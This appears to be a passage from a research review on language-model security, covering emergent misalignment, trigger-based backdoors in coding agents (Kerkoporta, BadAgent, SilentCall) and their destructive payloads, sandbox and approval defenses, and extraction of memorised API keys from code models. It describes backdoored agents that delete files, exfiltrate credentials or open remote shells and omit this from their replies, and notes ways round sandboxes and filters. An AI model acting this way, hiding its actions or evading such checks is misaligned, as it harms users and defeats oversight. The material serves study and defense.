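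In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening just one feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously normal models. They traced the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. The simplest form of this account is hard to reconcile with another of Wang and colleagues' experiments. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version. The loss of trained refusals can't explain the change in that model.

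The evidence does not yet show which explanation is right. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training methods, so the explanations are hard to test against each other. They also warn that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that some tests wrongly count a loss of ability as misalignment.

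Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task, so stopping training early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned. This helps mainly against accidental misalignment, because an attacker has no reason to stop early.

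In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model using bad financial advice. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect and protect the model against further bad training. The protection disappeared when the researchers made the good answers as short as the bad ones. This casts doubt on claims that the effect is easy to reverse, more than on whether it occurs.

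### Why a rule about code can be too narrow

Suppose a developer forbids insecure code and enforces the rule with a scanner. An attacker who poisoned only coding examples could still cause the model to give a patient dangerous medical advice when a trigger appears. The scanner would have no code to check, and the advice would fall outside the developer's forbidden set F(x).

Tests of ordinary conversation might not find this harm either. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixed-data experiment, a model that answered a question normally in plain conversation could give a misaligned answer when the prompt asked for Python formatting. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code would need to test it with questions about medicine, money and personal safety in coding formats as well.

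Emergent misalignment can depend on a trigger, as a jailbreak backdoor does, but it makes a model give harmful answers to harmless questions rather than comply with harmful requests. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and found little change. Someone who wants a model to write malware on request therefore can't count on one that has only learned to write insecure code.

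That test used models trained on financial advice, so it is only indirect evidence about malware. Domingues and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code, but excluded malware requests for those models because they were looking for effects outside the training domain and malware is too close to it.

### An attacker who already has the weights

One objection is that an attacker with the weights doesn't need a trigger, because he can train the refusals away. Domingues and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data, or even harmless data, made models refuse less. Some of these studies trained only a small set of additional weights.

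The objection is correct for someone who runs the model on his own computer and wants the malware for himself. He is the only user, so he gains nothing by keeping refusals in place for everyone else, and a trigger would only complicate the training.

When another organisation hosts the model, the attacker can send prompts to it but can't alter its weights, so he has to influence the training from outside, for example as an annotator. If he removed the refusals for everyone, the developer would probably notice in routine tests and withdraw the model. A trigger lets the model keep passing those tests while complying with his requests. The hosted model may also be more capable than any he could download. He still has to get past the developer's filters and account checks, including any that reserve the strongest cyber abilities for vetted users.

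A trigger is also useful to an attacker who has the weights but needs someone else to accept the model. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model or offers it as a service. The organisation that adopts it can first test it and give it more safety training, but does not know the trigger.

On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the older attacks they tried succeeded on 97.6% of harmful requests with the trigger and 98.1% without it. The trigger made almost no difference because the attack had, in effect, removed the refusals for everyone. A company that tested this model with 208 harmful requests, without the trigger, would get about 204 harmful answers and reject it immediately.

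Zhang and colleagues' own backdoor succeeded 98.6% of the time with the trigger and 1.4% without it. In the same test, without the trigger, the company would get about three harmful answers from the backdoored model and none from the clean one. If both models were equally safe and gave three harmful answers between them, all three would come from the backdoored model by chance about one time in eight, so the company could easily dismiss the difference.

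After the model passes, the attacker still needs a way to send it prompts. He might work for the company or use a public service built on the model. If the company gives the model only to a small group of trusted staff, he may never get to use the backdoor.

Commercial fine-tuning services fall between these cases. A customer of OpenAI's service supplies the training examples, but the company keeps the weights. OpenAI also applies safety filters to the fine-tuning, though it lifted them for Dubiński and colleagues' research. A trigger could hide the effect of harmful examples from someone who tests the finished model, but it would not hide the examples themselves from a filter that scans the training data.

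The evidence is stronger for attackers who control the weights than for those who can only contribute data. Rando and Tramèr's annotator needed about 5% of the preference data, and the model they released later scored only 26.9%. Souly and colleagues' attack was far more reliable, but they supplied the whole fine-tuning set. Guo and colleagues' attack is more worrying for code models because it needs less data and targets a method that developers use to train models for programming. None of the three teams attacked a commercial model through data that its developer had collected.

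## Coding agents that take a forbidden action when triggered

In the attacks described so far, the model only writes text, and someone still has to accept the clinic's poisoned upload function or run the malware. A coding agent's harness runs the model's tool calls, so a triggered agent can do damage before anyone reads its output.

### How a trigger reaches an agent

Suppose the programmer at the clinic asks an agent to correct the date format in the appointment list. The agent goes through its loop of tool calls and results:

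1. The harness sends the model her request with the rest of the context.
2. The model returns a tool call that lists the project's files.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the file names to the context. One file, from a package the clinic installed last year, has the trigger in its name.
4. The model returns two tool calls. One opens the appointment code, and the other is the payload.
5. The harness runs both calls and adds their results to the context. The model then corrects the date format and reports that it has done so.

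The programmer did not type the trigger and had no reason to read the list of file names that contained it. She could have rejected a completion model's suggestion, but with an agent, the last chance to stop the payload is after the model outputs it and before the harness runs it.

Agents also do far more than a user can easily follow. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session can go through the loop hundreds of times. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

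A backdoored agent can also learn not to mention the forbidden action in its reply. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned it. When the researchers showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The agents therefore learned to omit the upload from the poisoned examples, whose replies never mentioned it.

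### BadAgent and the move to native tool calls

In *BadAgent*, one of the first attacks on agents, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on data that was 50% poisoned. In one task, a phrase in the user's request made the agent download and run a malicious program. In two others, the trigger was a button or product on a web page, so the attacker did not need access to the agent.

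The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time, and the agents never took the hidden action on clean inputs. Further fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate at 90% or more.

Those agents wrote their actions as text that another program had to interpret, and their tasks were fairly short. Syros and colleagues designed Kerkoporta for newer coding agents, which reason in writing, work over many steps and return tool calls in a fixed format that the harness can run directly.

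### The Kerkoporta attack

The attacker in this study fine-tunes an open model and publishes it, then has no control over who downloads it or which harness they use. Syros and colleagues attacked two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters (4B and 9B), because people can run models of this size on ordinary hardware.

They tested three payloads:

- The workspace wipe deletes the files in the agent's working folder, which harms availability. The task ends there because the agent has nothing left to work on.
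- The startup hook changes a file that the user's command line reads whenever it opens. From then on, the computer sends the attacker every command run there, which harms confidentiality.
- The remote shell lets the attacker connect to the machine and run commands on it, which harms integrity.

The agent can still finish the requested task after installing the hook or opening the remote shell.

The training had two stages. The model first learned from solved coding tasks, some of which the researchers had altered so that a trigger appeared in a tool result and the payload followed. Each poisoned example had a matching clean one without the trigger, in which the agent continued its work. The model then practised ordinary coding tasks with reinforcement learning to regain skill it had lost in the first stage.

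### Success in unfamiliar repositories

The researchers tested the backdoor on tasks similar to the training examples and on five public repositories that the model had not seen in training. In the repositories, they gave the agent harmless jobs, such as summarising the project or describing its tests, and placed the trigger in a file's name or text. They ran each job 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without.

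| Payload | Model | Familiar tasks, 25% poison rate | Unfamiliar repositories, 25% | Familiar tasks, 50% | Unfamiliar repositories, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace wipe | 4B | 95.3% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| Workspace wipe | 9B | 100% | 49.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Startup hook | 4B | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| Startup hook | 9B | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Remote shell | 4B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
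| Remote shell | 9B | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

The attack worked well on familiar tasks at both poison rates. In unfamiliar repositories, it succeeded 32.7% to 63.4% of the time at the lower rate and 84.1% to 94.8% at the higher one. The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to attack.

Results varied widely across the five repositories behind these averages. At the 25% poison rate, the 4B model wiped the workspace every time in one repository but never produced any of the three payloads in another. With so few repositories, the averages are a poor guide to how well the attack would work in a sixth.

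The rates for unfamiliar repositories count only runs in which the agent came across the trigger. A trigger in a file that the agent never opens has no effect. With the startup hook in the 4B model at the higher poison rate, the agent came across the trigger in 90 of 100 runs, and the attack succeeded in 85.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared in the clean runs. The exception was the 9B model with the remote shell payload at the higher poison rate, where the false-trigger rate was 25% in one repository and 5% on average.

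But with about 100 clean runs per combination, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be enough to expose the attack after thousands of downloads.

### Different harnesses

Syros and colleagues created the training examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and then tested the backdoored models in two other harnesses without adapting the models. In these runs, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time for the 4B model and 91.0% for the 9B model under Claude Code. The rates were 74.0% and 77.0% under Pi, an open-source harness, and 37.3% and 63.0% under OpenAI's Codex.

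The researchers think the tools' formats explain much of the difference. Pi's tool for running commands is similar to Claude Code's, while Codex requires the same command in a different form. When a model produced the payload, it nearly always did so correctly, so changing the harness mainly affected whether the backdoor activated.

An attacker may instead want the backdoor to work in only one harness. The researchers trained models to produce the payload only when the trigger was present and the harness offered a particular tool found in Claude Code. The attack then succeeded 62.8% of the time in the 4B model and 95.0% in the 9B model. It never succeeded when the researchers removed the tool or ran the models under Pi.

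A company that tests such a model in one harness and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor, even if its test files contain the trigger. The binding was less precise in the 9B model, which produced the payload in 1% to 5% of clean runs across the three conditions.

### The loss and recovery of coding skill

Learning the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary programming. The researchers measured this with TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix 500 real problems in Python projects. These scores include tasks that ran out of time:

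| Model and test | Original model | After implanting the backdoor | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The 4B model regained much of its skill and beat the original on one test, which could give people a reason to download it. But the original did not receive the extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that a backdoored model can beat a clean one with the same training.

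The evidence of recovery is weaker for the 9B model. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost performance, but this depends on excluding tasks that ran out of time. Without those tasks, the 9B model scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2%. After the first training stage, it had run out of time on SWE-bench Verified twice as often as the original, perhaps because it had learned to write longer reasoning. A user would probably notice that the model was slow without realizing it had a backdoor.

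The reinforcement learning barely affected the backdoor. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the 4B model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the 9B model.

### Reasoning that gives the backdoor away

In the poisoned examples, the model's written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the trigger before the payload and another of the payload after it. To test whether this mattered, Syros and colleagues removed these acknowledgements from the training examples for the startup hook and kept the poison rate at 50%.

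In unfamiliar repositories, the success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to 0% for the 9B model. Apparently, the models needed to write down the connection between trigger and payload to apply it in a new repository.

This helps a defender because the acknowledgement comes before the tool call. A monitor that reads the reasoning could recognise it and stop the harness from running the call. In this setup, an attacker who trains the model to omit the acknowledgement also loses nearly all of the attack's success outside familiar tasks.

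Without the acknowledgement, the 9B model still succeeded on 60.9% of familiar tasks, compared with 1.6% for the 4B model. The researchers suggest that larger models might learn the backdoor without the acknowledgement, but they have not tested this. Other work reports backdoored models whose written reasoning looks innocent, so innocent-looking reasoning does not prove that a model is safe.

### Why these attacks used so much poison

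The 50% poison rate used by Syros and colleagues seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents can be enough, partly because the two groups count differently. Syros and colleagues compare the number of poisoned examples with about 2,400 clean ones, so their two rates correspond to about 600 and 1,200 poisoned examples. The matching clean examples further reduce the poisoned share of the full training set.

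The researchers assume an attacker who also controls the fine-tuning and can use any number of poisoned examples, unlike someone who plants documents on the web. They tested only two poisoning rates and did not look for the lowest that would work.

The payload is also harder to learn. In the 250-document experiment, the model only had to produce gibberish after the trigger. A coding agent has to detect the trigger in a long tool result, write a valid tool call and, for two of the payloads, return to its original task.

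Kerkoporta needed the higher poison rate mainly for unfamiliar repositories. At 25%, the attack already succeeded on 85.9% to 100% of familiar tasks, so 600 examples would have seemed sufficient if the researchers had tested only those tasks.

Because the clean data stayed the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share made the difference. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the two separately in 161 training runs. The backdoor never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more. This supports the view that the number matters more than the share, although the number needed here is much higher than 250.

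The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When at most half the examples were poisoned, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the payload on no more than 2% of clean inputs. When more than half were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did.

Other agent attacks have needed fewer examples. Wang and colleagues used at most 500, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions against calling the contamination tiny, because half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. In one of its attacks, the attacker poisons websites or tools that a developer's agents use while collecting training data, and so needs no access to the fine-tuning.

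### Small models, an artificial trigger and no field cases

The Kerkoporta results come from two small models in one family. They provide little evidence about large commercial models, which an outsider can't fine-tune in secret and publish under the developer's name.

The trigger was an invented word that would not normally appear in a project. This probably helped keep false triggers low, but the attacker has to get the word into the victim's files, for instance through a package the victim installs. More natural triggers are possible, such as the date Pallakonda and colleagues used.

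*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes another backdoor, placed in the chat template, a small program distributed with a model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. When the conversation contains an ordinary phrase that programmers use when they want an app finished, the template adds a hidden instruction. The agent then inserts a link to the attacker's script into the web page it is building. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so replacing the template would remove the backdoor.

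Syros and colleagues ran their experiments in sandboxes, did not release the models, and report no case of such a backdoor in real use. Zhong and colleagues divide model failures into wrong actions, instructions the model did not follow, and prompt injection, with no category for backdoors. This is only weak evidence that backdoors are absent, since a user whose agent deleted a project would probably assume it was a mistake.

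### What a sandbox would stop

Syros and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limited tool access, but did not measure how well these would work against their payloads. The likely effects follow from what each payload has to do:

| Payload | No network access | Agent can write only to the project | User approves each command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace wipe | No protection | Protects files outside the project | Stops it if the user reads the command |
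| Startup hook | May only delay the leak | Stops the installation | Stops it if the user understands the change |
| Remote shell | Stops it if the block covers incoming connections | Limits what the attacker can alter | Stops it if the user recognises the command |

The workspace wipe is the hardest action for a sandbox to prevent, because the agent needs write access to the project. Anthropic also notes this limit in its Claude Code documentation. A backup outside the sandbox would reduce the damage.

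Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the harm in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three. A backdoored agent might not reverse its own payload, but any file it deleted would remain recoverable until the user accepted the deletion.

The startup hook has to change a file in the user's home directory, outside the project. *Permission Denied* (2026) evaluates coding agents in locked-down environments where that directory is read-only, so the change would fail.

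Blocking only the agent's network access would not be enough, because the agent can install the hook without a connection. If the programmer later opens her own command line outside the sandbox, the hook could send the commands she types over her normal connection. If the agent ran in a temporary container with its own home directory, the hook would disappear with the container.

Claude Code gained controls on both file access and network connections in October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Anthropic argues that both are needed because an agent with an open network can send out private files, while one with open file access can escape the sandbox and gain a network connection. But the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. An attacker might avoid it by training the model to change a startup file with the file-editing tool, which runs outside the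 sandbox but has separate permission rules in the harness.

To stop the remote shell, the network block has to cover incoming connections and any program the agent leaves running. Limits on file access would not stop the connection, but they would also apply to the attacker if the shell runs inside the sandbox. The attacker could still read the clinic's private keys if the sandbox restricts only writing.

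These protections also have to be switched on. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, one had no sandbox for shell commands, three left it off by default, and two had it on. Many harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, so the user might be asked to approve the payload.

### Whether anyone would refuse the command

In principle, human approval could stop all three payloads, but Syros and colleagues left human intervention out of their study. Evidence about how people use approval prompts suggests that many payloads would get through.

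Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that people in Anthropic's testing caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

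*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most permission prompts show only the raw command on a single line. A user might recognise a command that deletes everything, but a change to a startup file can look like ordinary setup work. Users can also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations.

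Many harnesses use filters to decide which commands need approval. A filter that checks for the usual deletion command can miss a short program that deletes the same files. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked a command's wording rather than its effect.

In the testing that Hyrax describes, Anthropic's classifier, which reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did as well late in a session as early on. By August 2026, Anthropic had made its automatic mode the default on several Claude Code plans.

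Pallakonda and colleagues tested a similar defence against a backdoored agent's payload. A small classifier checks each tool call, and a language model then judges whether the user's request justifies the most suspicious ones. The best open version caught every example of the payload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, or about five in a 300-call session. All the malicious calls contained the same payload, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch other payloads. The researchers plan to release the monitor publicly, which would let an attacker test payloads against it.

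## How code models reveal secrets without any backdoor

A code model can reveal secrets even if nobody has tampered with it. An attacker can use a backdoor to make such leaks more frequent, so it helps to know how often they happen without one.

### Four sources of a suggested secret

Suppose the programmer at the clinic is writing code that sends appointment reminders through a text-message service. The service requires an API key, a string that tells it which account to charge. She types the name of the setting, and the model fills in a key. It could have come from any of four places:

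| Source | What the model did | Whose account is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproduced a key that another company published by mistake | The other company's |
| Invention | Made up a string in the right format | Nobody's |
| Current project | Copied the key from a settings file in its context | The clinic's, if the code leaves the project |
| The programmer | Repeated a key she typed earlier | The clinic's, if the code leaves the project |

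The model has memorised a key only if it reproduces it from training data. The programmer can't identify the source by looking at the key, because real and invented keys both look random. She can search her own project to see whether the model copied the key from there. To tell a memorised key from an invented one, someone has to search public code or try the key on the service, which could mean using a stranger's account.

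Researchers who control a model's training can distinguish memorising from copying. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, trained a language model on examples that contained four-digit numbers. When the number was visible in the context during training, the model learned to copy it. The model then always gave the new number when researchers put one in the context, and showed no sign of remembering the original when they hid the number.

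Memorisation was worst when the training context contained no information about the number. It was less severe when the context contained the number disguised as binary digits or as a list of fruit that stood for the digits, and the simpler disguise led to less memorisation. Many keys in public code resemble the worst case, because nothing earlier in the file reveals them.

### How secrets reach the training data

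Programmers often write a key directly into a program to get it working, then publish the project without removing it. Deleting the key later may not help, because a repository usually keeps old versions of its files. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands of new secrets leaking every day.

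These secrets are easy to find. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024), Nie, Xu and colleagues searched public code for six common types of credential and collected 25,353 files. Of these, 15,123 contained strings in the format of a Google API key.

Coding agents have added another source of exposed secrets: configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data. These files often need credentials for those tools. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting secrets, counted 24,008 unique secrets in public Model Context Protocol configuration files in 2025.

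Private code can also enter the training data if a company trains on its users' prompts or projects. Zhao and colleagues mention a user's allegation that the coding tool ZCode uploaded complete project histories without clear consent. The allegation does not show that anyone trained a model on the files.

### Why a model remembers a random string

Let c be the code that comes before a key, and let the key s consist of the tokens s₁ to sₘ. The probability that the model writes the whole key is

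P(s | c) = p(s₁ | c) × p(s₂ | c, s₁) × … × p(sₘ | c, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁).

Training raises each of these probabilities, as it does for any other text. A model can predict much of an ordinary loop from its general knowledge of programming, but that knowledge doesn't help with a random key, so the model has to store the key to predict it well.

A model is more likely to memorise a key that appears many times in its training data, because training on each copy raises the probability of the same tokens again. A key can end up in many repositories if people copy the project that contains it. Larger models also have more room to store such details. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2023) found that memorisation increased with the number of parameters.

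The code around a key also affects whether the model reproduces it. If thousands of different keys follow the same common line, that line does little to make any one of them more likely. A provider's name, a web address or an unusual variable name can narrow the possibilities to keys from a few places in the training data.

*CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) found that more specific prompts made Codex, the OpenAI model that then powered Copilot, much more likely to produce apparent leaks. A generic request for a password produced one about 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 26% with a more specialised prompt, such as one that included the first character of a password. Some of these outputs may have been invented, since a more specific prompt can also lead to a more convincing fake.

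A completion prompt can make a code model output a memorised key by recreating the code that came before it. The start of the key may be hard to predict, but each correct token makes the next one easier. Nie and colleagues observed this in StarCoder2-15B, an open code model. In the 100 real Google keys they examined, the first few tokens typically had low probabilities, but by the tenth step the probabilities were above 90%. The probabilities for invented keys stayed scattered.

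Suppose a key has 16 tokens, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of the first four and 0.95 to each of the other 12, given the correct tokens before it. The probability of the whole key is 0.2⁴ × 0.95¹² ≈ 0.0009, or about one in 1,200. A programmer who sees one suggestion will almost certainly not receive this key, but someone who requests 3,000 suggestions has a more than 90% chance of getting it at least once.

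### What counts as extractable

A string s from the training data D is extractable if some prompt p leads the model to output it:

s ∈ D and f(p) = s, where p does not contain s.

The last condition excludes copying. Because models choose tokens with some randomness, a study should also state how many attempts it allowed.

Some researchers also count outputs that differ from s by a few characters. One wrong character usually makes an API key useless, so exact matches are the right measure for keys. But a nearly exact copy of a medical note or a company's pricing algorithm can still reveal everything important.

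A match proves more when the secret is longer. A Google key has 35 variable characters, each with 64 possible values, which allows about 10⁶³ combinations. A model could not plausibly match a real key by luck. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so a match means very little without other evidence.

Outside researchers usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they search GitHub for the model's outputs instead. This can miss real leaks, because a key that its owner has deleted looks the same as an invented one. It can also count harmless strings as leaks, such as sample keys from a service's instructions. Niu and colleagues therefore treated outputs with many search results as less likely to be real secrets.

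Relying on GitHub also means that researchers can mostly confirm only leaks of secrets that are still public, which an attacker could have found by searching GitHub. A model adds more risk when it reveals a secret that is no longer online or never was, but those leaks are the hardest to confirm.

### Early tests of Copilot and CodeWhisperer

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested six code completion tools with 900 prompts covering 18 types of credential. They took public files that each contained a credential, removed it, and asked each tool to fill the gap. They also removed other secrets from each file so that the tool could not copy them.

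Copilot produced 2,702 plausible secrets, meaning strings that had the right format and passed checks for obvious fakes. The researchers found 200 of these (7.4%) on GitHub. Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129, of which 18 (14%) were on GitHub. Counting every plausible string as a leak would greatly overstate the problem, even if some of the unmatched strings were real keys that their owners had deleted.

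Only two of the keys worked, and both were examples that the payments company Stripe had published. The experiment showed that the tools could reproduce strings from public code, but it did not give the researchers access to anyone's private account.

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu and colleagues looked for personal information as well as credentials. They wrote some prompts by hand, generated others from templates, and took the rest from GitHub files. Codex generated five answers for each prompt. The researchers used a statistical test to remove about 20% of the answers as unlikely to come from the training data, then searched GitHub for the rest and checked the likely leaks by hand.

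They confirmed leaks from 43 prompts, or about 8% of those tested. The prompts were designed to cause leaks, so this rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary programmer would see one. Codex also tended to give information about someone other than the person named in the prompt. For instance, a request for one person's phone number might return the number of someone whose details appeared nearby in the training data.

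These results are dated. OpenAI has replaced Codex several times, and the name now refers to a coding agent. GitHub also has a filter that, according to Salva's guide, cuts off Copilot responses containing credentials.

### Larger extraction tests on open models

Nie and colleagues tested five open code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 1,200 files, 200 for each type of credential. Each prompt contained up to seven lines of the code that came before the credential, plus the fixed characters that start every credential of that type. Their method, DESEC, used token probabilities to favour strings that looked memorised.

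DESEC produced 2,684 plausible secrets across the five models. The researchers classed 1,076 as real after testing them on the service or finding them on GitHub, and excluding obvious usage examples. The total may include the same key more than once because it adds up the results from each model.

| Tested system | Prompts | Plausible secrets | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Huang and colleagues | 900 | 2,702 | 200 | 7.4% |
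| CodeWhisperer, Huang and colleagues | 900 | 129 | 18 | 14.0% |
| Five open models, Nie and colleagues | 1,200 per model | 2,684 | 1,076 | 40.1% |

The higher share in the last row doesn't mean that open models leak more than commercial ones. DESEC needs token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. When Nie and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' method on the same five models, they found only 230 real secrets. A low count can therefore result from a weak extraction method, even when the models have memorised many secrets.

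The smallest model produced the fewest real secrets, 95, and CodeLlama 13B produced the most, 358. The largest model, StarCoder2-15B, produced 210, so size alone does not explain the differences. The models also learned from different data. The most common type of real secret was a Stripe test key, which programmers use to test payments without moving money.

Other studies measure memorisation of code in general. The survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) reports that attacks on three older models extracted up to 47% of the code they targeted. Al-Kaswan and colleagues built their benchmark from samples they had already identified as vulnerable, so an extraction rate from such a test does not apply to training data as a whole.

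Two newer studies suggest that the measured rate of memorisation depends strongly on which code is tested and how copies are counted. For pre-training data, *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested only Java code that appeared more than three times and mainly counted exact matches, so its results do not show how often models reveal rarer code. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that models memorised licences, which many projects repeat word for word, far more often than any other type of text. But the models also memorised some unique code, and most of their copies were inexact, so a test that counts only exact matches would miss most copies.

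### Keys recovered from current models

Zhao and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026. They assumed an attacker who can read a model's answers but can't see its weights or token probabilities. Their method trains a local model to imitate the target's answers, then searches the local model for likely keys.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers first fine-tuned three open models on code containing keys they controlled, 100 for each of five services. Depending on the model, simply asking recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys per service, and the new method recovered 34 to 49. These models were fine-tuned on a small dataset full of keys, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a commercial model trained on a vast amount of other text would leak them.

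Even then, most of the candidate keys were false. In the test with the mildest changes to the original code, only about 2% to 24% were real, depending on the service. An attacker without a list of the real keys would have to try many useless ones, and the service might notice.

The researchers then tried three models that they had not trained. They published six partly masked examples of recovered keys:

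- three from Qwen3-27B;
- one from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex;
- two from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

Five of the six keys were for DeepSeek's service and one was for Google's. All six matched strings on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the keys still worked.

This is the most direct evidence that recent commercial models can still reproduce credentials from public code, despite the safeguards their developers have added. But Zhao and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made or how many other keys were false, so their six examples do not show whether the problem is more or less common than in 2023.

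### Why leaks in Copilot repositories do not prove memorisation

GitGuardian sampled about 20,000 repositories that used Copilot and found at least one leaked secret in 6.4% of them, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories.

The comparison doesn't show who wrote any of the secrets, so it can't establish that Copilot inserted memorised keys into the other 360. The clinic's programmer might have pasted in her own key before she used Copilot, or Copilot might have copied it from one of her files. Repositories that use Copilot may also differ from others in ways that affect leaks, such as being more active or connecting to more online services that require keys.

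GitGuardian suggests that models may write more insecure code and, more importantly, that coding assistants may encourage programmers to put speed ahead of security. It doesn't attribute the difference to memorisation. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though that doesn't make its count wrong.

A better test would check whether each leaked key had appeared in someone else's public code before Copilot's training. It would also need editor records showing that Copilot had suggested the key. If a key belonged to the repository's owner and had never appeared anywhere else, memorisation could not explain the leak.

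### Removing secrets and duplicates before training

The most direct countermeasure is to remove secrets from the data before training. A scanner can look for strings that match a known credential format and replace them with a placeholder. This works less well for personal details and for passwords, which can be almost any string. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) concludes that removing personal data from training text reduces leaks but does not prevent them.

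Scanning also produces false alarms. When Nie and colleagues collected their files, they had to discard roughly one in six, judging by their figures, because the apparent key was just part of a longer string. A developer who deleted every file with a match would lose many harmless programs, so replacing only the matching string would do less damage.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces how often the model trains on the same secret. But deleting identical files does not remove a key that appears in 20 different programs. The developer would have to find the key in each of them. Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy, and a model can memorise some text that appears only once.

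### Differential privacy and unlearning

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one example. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible models O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ eᵇ × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The number b, usually written ε, is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for failure.

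Suppose only one example in D contains the clinic's key, and D′ leaves that example out. Let O be the set of models that reliably output the key in response to a certain prompt. A model trained on D′ has practically no chance of being in O, because its training data doesn't include the key. A model trained on D therefore has at most about a δ chance of being in O. If δ is one in a million, the key is very well protected.

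The protection weakens quickly if the key appears in several examples. For k examples, the allowance in the standard guarantee rises from δ to as much as k × e^((k−1)b) × δ. With b = 1 and 20 copies of the key, the allowance is more than 3,000, which makes the guarantee meaningless because no probability can exceed 1. A developer who uses differential privacy therefore still needs to remove duplicates.

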